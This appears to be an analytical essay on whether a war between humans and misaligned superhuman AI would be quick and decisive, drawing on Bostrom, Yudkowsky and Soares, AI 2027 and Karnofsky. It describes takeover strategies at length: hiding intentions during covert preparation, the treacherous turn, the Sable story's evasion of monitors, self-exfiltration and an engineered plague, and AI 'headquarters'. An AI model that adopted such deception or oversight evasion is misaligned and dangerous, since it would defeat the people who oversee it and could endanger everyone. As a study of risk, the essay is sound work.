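# Would a war between humans and superhuman machines be quick and decisive? The arguments, and the influence of The Terminator

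## What "quick" and "decisive" mean in a war with machines

A war between humans and superhuman machines is a hypothetical conflict in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work try to take control of the world, and people try to stop them. Most people know the idea from films. In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, a military computer network turns on its makers, the fighting goes on for decades, and the humans win. But many of the philosophers, computer scientists and scholars of international relations who have written about such a conflict expect humans to lose, possibly before they know they are at war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likens people who hope to control a determined superhuman AI to small children who hope to control an adult.

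Whether AI systems would become misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with human ones, is a separate question from whether misaligned systems could win a war. The course of a war would depend on capability, so we can assume for the sake of argument that capable AIs with goals opposed to ours try to defeat humanity. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, consider it uncertain whether the goals would clash at all. They also point out that the machines would not have to hate anyone. A system that wanted the land, energy or materials we depend on would have reason enough to push people aside, much as a dam builder floods an anthill.

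### Three periods, three clocks

How long such a war would last depends on when it is considered to have started. *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2014) divides an AI takeover into phases. After a burst of self-improvement, the AI enters a covert preparation phase, in which it works out its plan and may hide its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down. The overt implementation phase begins when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs to hide.

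A slightly modified version of Bostrom's scheme, with three phases, is more useful for discussing war. During hidden preparation, an AI gathers money, computers, human allies and perhaps weapons while seeming to cooperate. Open conflict runs from the first unmistakable attack until humans can no longer resist in an organised way. The aftermath is everything that follows, which could include hunting for survivors, occupying places the fighting never reached and rebuilding the world for the AI's purposes.

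Suppose that an AI spends two years in hidden preparation, breaks all organised resistance in three days, and then takes ten years to bring the whole planet under its control. A soldier who counted only the open fighting would call this a three-day war. An investigator who counted from the first stolen server to the end of organised resistance would say the defeat took two years, and an islander whom the machines reached last would say twelve. All three would be right, so two writers can picture the same events and still disagree about whether the war would be "fast".

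Published scenarios also put a short attack between a much longer buildup and aftermath. AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the one where companies and governments keep racing each other, an AI that is working against its makers appears in September 2027, and its successors win the trust of officials, generals and the public. They attack with biological weapons in mid-2030, a little under three years later. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. By 2035, about five years after the attack, the machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and are still expanding.

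The scenario also includes a date that fits none of the three clocks. Kokotajlo and colleagues mark December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control of their future. By that reckoning, humanity's defeat was settled two and a half years before the attack, while the economy was booming and most people were happy. Someone who asks how quick the war would be might want to know how long the shooting would last or how long people would have to do something about it, and the two answers can be very different.

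Hidden preparation could run much longer than three years. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a machine that does not age has little reason to hurry. It could spend decades making itself indispensable to power grids, finance, health care and government, until human resistance would be negligible. On this view, a long hidden period makes a short open conflict possible. But the AI does not fully control the timing, because people may discover what it is doing. In AI 2027, researchers collect evidence that the system is deceiving them, but an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it. If two of the six had voted the other way, the AI would have had to fight early, give up, or find another way to proceed.

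The boundary between hidden preparation and open conflict can also blur. In a later comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's ideas, Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover need not look like robots against humans. It might look like a third world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them or secretly manipulating events, and somehow in charge when the war ends. People in such a war would know they were fighting but be mistaken about who their enemy was. Since the AI's own attack never becomes unmistakable, the definitions above would classify years of open slaughter as hidden preparation, which is awkward but does reflect the victims' failure to see that the AI was attacking them.

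### Defeat, disempowerment and extinction

An outcome is decisive if the losing side cannot later reverse it. People who write about losing to machines often mean one of three outcomes and switch between them.

Military defeat means that humans can no longer resist in an organised way. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Extinction means that no humans are left. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), an overview of expert opinion, lists extinction and permanent disempowerment as the two outcomes that the most worried experts foresee. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "loss of control" to mean AI systems disempowering humanity, and notes that this could involve extinction, which implies that it need not.

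These outcomes do not always occur together. Germany and Japan suffered complete military defeat in 1945 but were governing themselves again within about a decade. Disempowerment can happen without a battle. By 2029 in AI 2027, most people live on a luxurious state income, leaders only appear to lead, and everyone knows that the machines would win a fight. If the story had ended there, without an attack, humans would already have lost nearly everything that a war decides except their lives. Extinction can happen without a winner, because an AI whose attack wrecked the power supply and the factories along with the people could destroy itself too.

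The difference between defeating humanity and killing everyone matters most for claims about speed. Armies and governments might collapse in a day while submarine crews and families in remote valleys lived on for months or years. An argument that humanity could be beaten in a day therefore doesn't show that everyone could be killed in a day, which would require reaching people in many more places. It is just as common to make the opposite mistake and treat the survival of some people as evidence that they could win.

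### Decisive strategic advantage

The central technical term in this debate is decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom coined it for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. Barnett and Scher make explicit that nobody else can effectively challenge the holder. The term describes a position, so an AI could have a decisive strategic advantage for years without using it, as happens in the race ending of AI 2027.

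The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also cautions that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from both present and future attacks. For example, several states can devastate any country on earth with nuclear weapons, yet none of them rules the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue its rivals in most matters but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that fear too.

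An AI might also attack without a decisive advantage. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, though not necessarily to rule it. Sotala worries that an AI could act too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without winning. Such an AI may only want room to act on its own, or protection against more powerful AIs. An AI that waits for a decisive advantage can expect a short war, if it needs one at all, while an AI that attacks sooner risks a long war or defeat.

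Whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world remains in dispute. The opening post of the series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes the idea as an assumption behind much AI policy thinking. Most of the argument so far concerns one state using AI against another. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could strip a rival of its nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines and missile launchers, or by building a leak-proof missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right about states, a misaligned AI would face the same obstacle, at least while people control the weapons.

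### How capable, and how soon

Human-level AI can do what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do. Barnett and Scher define it similarly, as a drop-in replacement for any human remote worker. That phrase describes a single system, but an army would rarely face just one. Software can copy itself, so even AIs with no more than human skill could come to far outnumber their opponents.

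Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is an AI system or group of systems that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Definitions differ more than they seem to. AI 2027 defines it as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A machine that could out-plan the best living general might still lose to eight billion people who start with more factories and weapons. Amadori and colleagues note that some experts set a higher bar, an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Barnett and Scher go further and define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including military ones. Under their definition, the result of a war follows almost from the meaning of the word, and the main question is whether anyone will ever build such an AI.

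Fearon objects to the concept itself, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot now conceive. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the danger, but it is less help in predicting how a war would unfold, because nobody can estimate how fast an opponent would act if they cannot picture its methods.

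Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The most quoted measure comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's. The world economy now grows some 3.5 per cent a year and takes about twenty years to double, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. The same review warns that an economic measure can miss a takeoff inside a laboratory, where AI may improve rapidly before anyone puts it to use.

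Forecasts of how quickly AI will go from human-level to superhuman vary widely. Barnett and Scher assume less than a decade, and potentially much less. In AI 2027, it takes nine months to get from a program that matches the best human coder to full superintelligence. Speed matters for the war because a fast change could take others by surprise. In the discussion that Grace opened, Christiano imagined a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources that suddenly has 90 per cent, because what it is good at has become what counts. If the same change took many years, everyone else would have time to react. Christiano thought very fast change could well produce a decisive strategic advantage, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without it.

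The speed of a takeoff does not determine the speed of a war. In AI 2027, the AI waits two and a half years after a nine-month takeoff before it attacks. An AI that had developed over decades could still strike in an afternoon.

### Four answers

People who disagree about these questions seldom disagree about what would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments about AI that guests made on a long-running interview podcast. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about the risk of human extinction and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs, mainly because of different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do at present. They disagree about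 such things as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only one podcast's guests, but the same kinds of disagreement separate the main answers to whether a war with machines would be quick and decisive.

Some writers expect humans to be defeated suddenly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has predicted that everyone would die at practically the same moment. Others expect defeat to follow a build-up, in which AIs first gather the numbers, money and machinery to overpower humans. These AIs would not need to be much cleverer than people. Sceptics think humans would be hard to beat, because the machines would depend on power stations, supply chains and human labour that they could not easily replace while fighting. Some writers expect no war, either because both sides would do better out of a settlement or because people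 would gradually give up control. In a path that Amadori and colleagues describe, people hand over one economic, political and social function after another until they have no control left to fight for.

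## The case for a sudden and total defeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, expect a superhuman AI to defeat humanity completely, with hardly any fighting. Nick Bostrom set out much of their reasoning earlier and with more qualifications. In outline, they argue that an AI that plans far better than people could foresee how people would respond to an attack. It would therefore hide its intentions while it looked for a means of attack that people could not counter. The open conflict would be short because the AI would wait to attack until it was nearly sure to win.

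The steps depend on each other. An AI that hid well but had only ordinary weapons might win the first day and then face a long war. If it could design a weapon humans could not counter but was unable to hide the work, its makers might switch it off.

### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), from the same online discussion of the book, summarises them:

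- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

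Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any living hacker would not have the hacking superpower unless it could out-hack all of them together. But an AI would not need all six superpowers at the start, because one that was very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself the others.

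The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small change in brains took our ancestors from living on the savannah to dominating the planet. Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size came before that and had no such effect. Perhaps a supercomputer would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great advantage. This is a good objection to inferring power from intelligence alone. It is weaker against Bostrom's list of superpowers, because he defines them by what an AI can get done. An AI that could out-hack and out-invent the rest of the world would be powerful whatever the history of brains, but it is an open question whether anyone will build one.

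In Bostrom's scenario, the covert preparation phase begins only after researchers have built a "seed AI" and it has improved itself into a superintelligence. So when the AI starts to plot, it is already far cleverer than anyone it needs to fool. In the overt phase, it might start by killing the humans to remove any opposition.

### Hiding, then striking once

Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". In the book passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter. Smarter driverless cars crash less often and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that intelligence makes machines safe. Researchers then test a promising new system in isolation, see only good behaviour, and release it. The tests reveal little, because a weak AI with hostile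 goals has every reason to behave as well as a friendly one. Once the hostile AI is strong enough, it attacks without warning or provocation.

The deception could take stranger forms. An AI that expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals might deliberately malfunction in a way that taught the engineers a false lesson and led them to trust the next system more. An AI might also start out with no hostile plan. Bostrom gives the example of a system that wants to please its sponsor and does useful work to that end, until it becomes intelligent enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please him more. If the sponsor could still stop it, the system would hide this plan.

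*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps. If the treacherous turn goes to plan, the AI completes the first step in secret. Anything people would recognise as war happens in the second, when they can no longer change the result.

Yudkowsky's best-known description of the second step comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that losing to a system of great cognitive power looks "at least as deadly as" a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In context, the sentence is a lower bound, though it is often quoted as a forecast. Yudkowsky describes one method, which uses microscopic machines that copy themselves, and argues that a real superintelligence would find something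 at least as good.

Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that could win a ten-year war would prefer to kill everyone within a second, because a slow attack gives people time to do something unforeseen. The AI would hide every hostile act while it raised its chance of success from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9999. It would strike when the disadvantages of further delay outweighed the remaining gain in safety.

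How long an AI would prepare before attacking depends on what it would lose by waiting. Yudkowsky has in mind a tiny loss, the few distant galaxies that move out of reach during the delay. An AI with rivals could lose much more, and *AGI Ruin* estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. An AI that expected a stronger competitor to appear, or its own makers to replace it, might reasonably attack with a 90 per cent or even a 60 per cent chance of success, and so risk the long war that the argument is supposed to rule out.

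Yudkowsky also stresses that people get only one "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failure, but they can't if the failure kills everyone. People can study weaker systems at length and still be wrong about the first one that is able to kill them. This is a strong argument about safety engineering, but in a war the AI would have a similar problem, because it has never overthrown a civilisation before either. It can run simulations and small trials, but it cannot rehearse the whole attack, and its enemies would learn from a failed attempt what they were facing.

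In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let heroes stop it at the last second. Any visible disaster would more probably come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it, such as that they need smarter AI to defend themselves. They also argue that the danger does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

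### "We'd Lose"

Chapter 6 of the book, "We'd Lose", covers the fight. One question listed in *Resources for Chapter 6* is whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage, and whether the war would be short depends on the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Jakub Kraus (2025) summarises their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Much of the relevant science may be unknown to us, as radar and nerve agents were to the cavalry. The switches in a computer chip are so much faster than neurons that a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would do almost six weeks of thinking in an hour. It could also hold far more in memory, copy itself in minutes and avoid some of our irrational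 habits.

The cavalry comparison combines two advantages that an AI might not have together. A modern army has knowledge that nobody had in 1825, but it also has the products of two centuries of industry. A modern general sent back to 1825 with an excellent memory and no equipment would lose to the cavalry, because turning knowledge into artillery would take years and the help of many people.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes a related argument from the game of Go. He notes that the program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and concludes that AI need not develop slowly enough for us to react. He adds that a clever enough system could learn from much less evidence than we need. Mathematically, each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen bits could single out one hypothesis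 in a million. But AlphaZero could play as many games as its hardware allowed because Go can be simulated entirely on a computer. To learn how a new weapon behaves in the real world, an AI might have to build one and wait for the results.

In the passages that Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence facing missing data would learn all it could from existing observations, fill gaps with simulation, and "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty". It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Overengineering is a sensible response, since a bridge builder who does not know the exact load can double the steel. But every extra experiment or spare weapon would make an AI that is trying to stay hidden more likely to be noticed. Kraus accepts that such methods could speed things up enormously but doubts that they would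 make inventions like self-copying microscopic factories easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The argument's central analogy comes from chess. Stockfish, a chess program, is far stronger than any human. Nobody can reliably predict its moves without being as good at chess as it is, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the human's loss as "ultimately, an easy call" in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide.

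Chess ratings can be used to estimate how a weaker player will do against a stronger one without predicting any of their moves. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Magnus Carlsen, the world's strongest human player, has been rated 2853, and one version of the chess program Stockfish about 3549. With a gap of 696 points, Carlsen could expect to score about 1.8 points per hundred games, presumably mostly from draws, though such estimates are rough when the gap is this wide.

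If the analogy holds, we would be unable to think of a way for a machine to beat us whether or not one existed. People often doubt that a machine could win because they can't think of how it would, but this inability isn't evidence either way.

Chess, however, favors the better player to an unusual degree. Both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and the pieces always move as ordered. Soldiers use "friction" to mean the delays, breakdowns and misunderstandings that disrupt a plan. An AI planning a war against humanity would have to cope with friction and with facts that are not on the internet, such as the position of a submarine or how a frightened general will react. It might prepare for many possibilities, but it could not calculate them the way Stockfish calculates a rook ending.

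Computers beat top professionals at poker over many hands, despite the hidden cards and luck. But hidden cards and luck still give a weaker player a chance in any one hand, and a surprise attack on humanity is like a single hand played for very high stakes. This is presumably why Yudkowsky's AI spends so long bringing its odds of success closer to 100% before it attacks.

Chess players start with equal forces, but in a war over the planet, people would begin with nearly all the factories, weapons and hands. A grandmaster who plays without a queen can lose to a decent club player, because superior skill makes up for only so much missing material. Nobody knows how large a handicap superhuman planning could overcome in a war. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the gap in ability would be wide enough to make the handicap irrelevant, and that the AI would in any case try to gain more resources before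 anyone knew a war had started.

The argument also doesn't show that defeat would be quick. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes "easy calls", about where things end up, from "hard calls", about how they get there. Adler's review of the book cites its other example, an ice cube in a cup of water, which will melt even though nobody can predict the movements of the molecules. But how long the ice takes to melt depends on the size of the cube and the temperature of the water. Similarly, Stockfish may need 25 moves to beat you, or 80. So even if defeat by a superintelligence is an easy call, defeat "within the same second" is a hard call by the book's own standard.

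### The three years of Sable

Part II of the book tells a story about one way humanity could go extinct, and the extinction takes much longer than a second. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 specialised chips to solve mathematical problems. The book estimates that a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable has that night, as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and a video retelling*. Sable spends only part of this effort on the mathematics. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still unsolved when the book appeared, but holds back because a proof would attract attention.

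The study guide gives enough intervals to put together a timetable, with the later dates approximate.

| Time since the first run | What Sable does | What people think is happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | Starts thinking in a way its monitors cannot follow; arranges for its retraining to spread its plan to future copies | A successful mathematics test |
| Some days | Reaches corporate customers, steals a copy of itself and finds 2,000 chips to run it on | A product launch |
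| Next two months | Gathers money, followers, robots and access to laboratories | Nothing unusual |
| Next three months | Sabotages rival AI companies | Scandals and technical trouble |
| About month 6 | Engineers the outbreak of a disease that causes cancer | A researcher's reckless experiment |
| About month 12 | Helps to treat patients, while AI fills the jobs of the dead; a tenth of humanity has died | A medical emergency |
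| Years 2 and 3 | Replaces more workers with humanoid robots as the cancers return | A disease that keeps coming back |
| After 3 years | Becomes superintelligent and, in about a week, learns to build with molecular machines | The population is still shrinking |

Under the definitions used here, nearly all of this is hidden preparation, although a great many people die during it. Nobody organises resistance to Sable because nobody knows it is attacking. Doctors even devote every available chip in the world to running it, since it designs the treatments. The story therefore supports the claim that secrecy shortens the open war, but the short war depends on the secret being kept. If a government had worked out in month eight where the disease came from, the conflict could have been long and ugly, with the AI still running on equipment that people maintained.

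Kraus finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI, since people would surely consider the possibility in a world where AI had already reached Sable's level. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's advanced cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting that an AI caused it.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) explains within the plot why the story is so slow. Sable does not kill everyone at the start because the data centres would stop with nobody to maintain them, a problem that the research group AI Impacts also raises against the one-second picture. Sable also cannot just make itself smarter, because further training might change its goals, and it needs three years to solve this alignment problem of its own. It becomes superintelligent only at the end, after its preparations. For most of the story it is therefore a good deal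 weaker than the AI that Bostrom describes, which becomes superintelligent before it starts to prepare.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* gives a different reason: the authors chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic's engineers let Sable improve itself as much as possible, and gone straight from the opening of the story to its end, but readers would have found that harder to believe. It would be unfair to treat this choice as an admission that the fast version is impossible. But the authors worked out the intermediate steps only in the slow version, and when they did, the AI needed people for three years.

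The last stage is fast. According to the study guide, Sable's molecular factories might double as often as once an hour. At that rate, one gram of them would become about a trillion tonnes in sixty hours if supplies never ran short. The authors suggest that the superintelligence probably kills the remaining people deliberately, but that it might not bother, since the waste heat from its power plants boils the oceans anyway. They describe this ending, unlike the route to it, as their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. This extinction might take days or months, and fighting back would hardly affect the outcome.

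The one-second claim and the three-year story concern different opponents. An AI that is already far more capable than humans and has its own means of production might defeat them almost at once, whereas one that still needs human technicians has a reason to keep them alive. The case for a sudden defeat is strongest if AI gains that capability and independence before anyone notices, or never depends on technicians at all.

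### One AI, far ahead

Sable has no equal in the story, and Alexander thinks the plot was arranged to keep it that way. Sable gets much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, which he calls a deus ex machina. Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, finds it more natural to imagine many competing AIs improving over years, with some time for developers to catch the early signs of danger. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as imagining one AI that goes from harmless to terrifying too fast for anyone to notice, and he does not understand why they expect this.

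*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a page on their website, answers that similar systems can have very different effects. If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction fades, and if it produces 1.02, it explodes. After a thousand generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about two billionths of its original size and the second has grown some 400 million times. Chimpanzee brains also resemble ours, yet chimpanzees have not built cities. These examples show that a small difference can be decisive if it crosses a threshold, but not that AI has such a threshold or that the second developer would reach it long after the first.

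*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes this, arguing that superintelligence does not automatically bring a decisive strategic advantage, because there may be no absolute level of ability above which one AI dominates the rest, and a small lead is usually not enough. A scientific breakthrough could be decisive if only one side had it, but knowledge spreads, and other teams may make the same discovery. This makes it less likely that one AI conquers the world overnight. The argument offers humans less reassurance, since several powerful AIs might fight each other or come to terms without taking our side.

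AI in Context's retelling partly answers Alexander's complaint. In this version, Sable runs as many separate copies, reasons in ordinary text and needs no major breakthrough, and it still takes over. But people and other AIs can read that text, so making Sable more like present systems also gives Galvanic a better chance of finding out what Sable is planning.

### Does it matter that nobody can say how?

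Critics often ask Yudkowsky and Soares how the machine would win, and object that every concrete answer sounds like science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any particular story is probably wrong. In *Resources for Part II*, they point out that a story made of individually plausible steps soon becomes improbable as a whole. If a plot has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of going as written, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance.

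They reply that an AI would have many routes to victory and would need only one. Having many routes can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. Twenty independent plans with a 10 per cent chance each would give an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they invite sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and predict that the AI in it will be either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

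The twenty plans are less independent than this argument assumes. Most of the routes in the Sable story require the AI to steal a copy of itself, hide its thinking and stay unnoticed while it gathers resources. If it cannot do those things, most of the plans fail together. Kraus argues that better protection of an AI's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), tighter security in biological laboratories and constant monitoring by simpler AIs would each obstruct many plots at once, including plots that nobody has thought of. A clever enough AI might get round all of these defences, but the case for that has to rest on the size of the gap in ability, not on the number of possible stories.

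Bostrom's claim is weaker and so easier to defend. He concludes that we can say, "without knowing anything about the detailed means", that a superintelligence would likely rearrange the earth's resources to suit its goals, provided that it has no intellectual peers and that people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. He does not claim that this would happen in a single second, and his prediction could fail if either condition is not met.

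Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch a version of their view that needs no sudden leap. AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, often doing things nobody quite intended, while people patch the problems as they appear. Things are mostly fine until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other", when the AIs reach the point where they would succeed if they acted together against us. There is no warning, and the AIs need not do anything that day. Years of ordinary business decisions would have left humanity unable to win, without any single machine having raced ahead of the rest.

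## The case for defeat after a long build-up

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable becomes superintelligent only after three years of preparation. Some writers argue that even machines with roughly human skills could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they controlled enough factories and weapons. This argument assumes less than Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, since it involves no mind far beyond ours and no weapon we can't picture. But the build-up would take time, because software needs computers to run on and somebody has to build the factories.

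Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He compares the danger to the Terminator films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He leaves aside why they would want to, and assumes that people keep building human-level AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them, he argues, even though they had no bodies here.

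### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky bases his population figure on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running one finished copy. Training means adjusting the AI's internal numbers until it performs well. Similarly, Microsoft spent a great deal of money developing Windows, but a customer can run it on a cheap laptop. Once training ends, the same computers can run many copies of the AI.

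Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, so the owner could instead use it to run some 300 million copies for a year.

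That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If anything, the headcount understates the labour, since a copy that never sleeps works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. Karnofsky also treats this number as a starting point. The AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, which might soon bring their numbers into the billions.

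The military comparison needs some care, because American soldiers have ships, aircraft and ammunition that 300 million copies of a remote worker would lack. Karnofsky expects people to supply much of what is missing, because companies and governments will find it profitable to let AIs run factories, vehicles and perhaps weapons. His argument therefore depends on people handing over this control as much as on the number of AIs.

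### What has changed since 2022

Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, as a single system from one enormous training run. For the computing power needed to run each copy, he used a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With the central estimate, the same computers would run about 30 million copies instead of 300 million. He also assumed that the training run would use about ten times the computing power that Cotra expected to be available for one in 2036.

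*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* (2022), a critique of the essay, calculates that 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Cotra thought developers might be willing to spend about $100 billion on one training run by 2040, so the price of computing would first have to fall a hundredfold. At the 2021 price, a copy would cost about $32,000 a year to run. The owner would have to pay for that year of computing on top of the training, although investors who had funded a gamble would probably pay again for a product that worked.

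If human-level AI needs less training than Karnofsky assumed, it will arrive sooner, but its owner will have fewer computers and so can run fewer copies at first. In AI 2027, the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, trains an early research assistant with 4 × 10^27 operations, 1/250 of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy needs as much computing power as he assumed, that many operations would be enough to run about 1.3 million copies for a year.

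AI 2027, published in April 2025, also projects that in March 2027 OpenBrain will run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, an AI that has fully automated programming. Kokotajlo and colleagues equate these with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed. The 200,000 copies are about 1,500 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure and roughly a tenth of the number of people in the US armed forces. Karnofsky's figure measures something different, since OpenBrain uses much of its computing power for training and experiments, and Agent-3 still lacks a good scientist's sense of what to study next. Even so, the first such AIs might have to multiply a great deal before their numbers alone made them a match for humanity.

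A large AI workforce may also achieve less than its size suggests. In the scenario, labour worth 1.5 million top coders makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because other steps hold up the work and each additional coder contributes less. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* points out that a manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to find them useful work and stop them getting in each other's way. A million surveillance drones might be easier to manage than a thousand bankers. New inventions would still need prototypes, trials and regulators' approval.

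These are mainly problems for a human employer. Copies of one AI that shared a goal could perhaps organise themselves, and the critique allows that more capable AIs might supervise the rest. It also finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible without hundreds of millions of copies. I think the calculation shows that a population of AIs could become very large, but who would win depends on what those AIs control.

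### Waiting until they can win

Karnofsky compares the run-up to an AI revolt with the run-up to a civil war. People who hate their government mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on it. They wait until they see a chance to band together and win, and then suddenly start fighting. Hostile AIs would likewise mostly behave while businesses installed more of them. A few would cause trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using AI. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time.

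The comparison also applies to humans, who could switch to fighting just as suddenly if they realised that AIs were about to revolt. Nearly everyone would have a reason to join in. Rebels rise when they believe they can win, and they are often wrong. A superintelligence might calculate its chances very accurately, but AIs with human-level judgement would be as prone as people to mistakes about timing. A premature attack, and therefore a long war, is more likely on this route to defeat than on the one Yudkowsky describes.

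If people discovered the plot early, they could attack or switch off the few places that housed most of the AIs. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would also need one or more "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run computers and factories, do research and build military equipment. A headquarters would not have to stay secret, because it might acquire enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People would know that the AIs there wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things, but might not know how serious the threat was.

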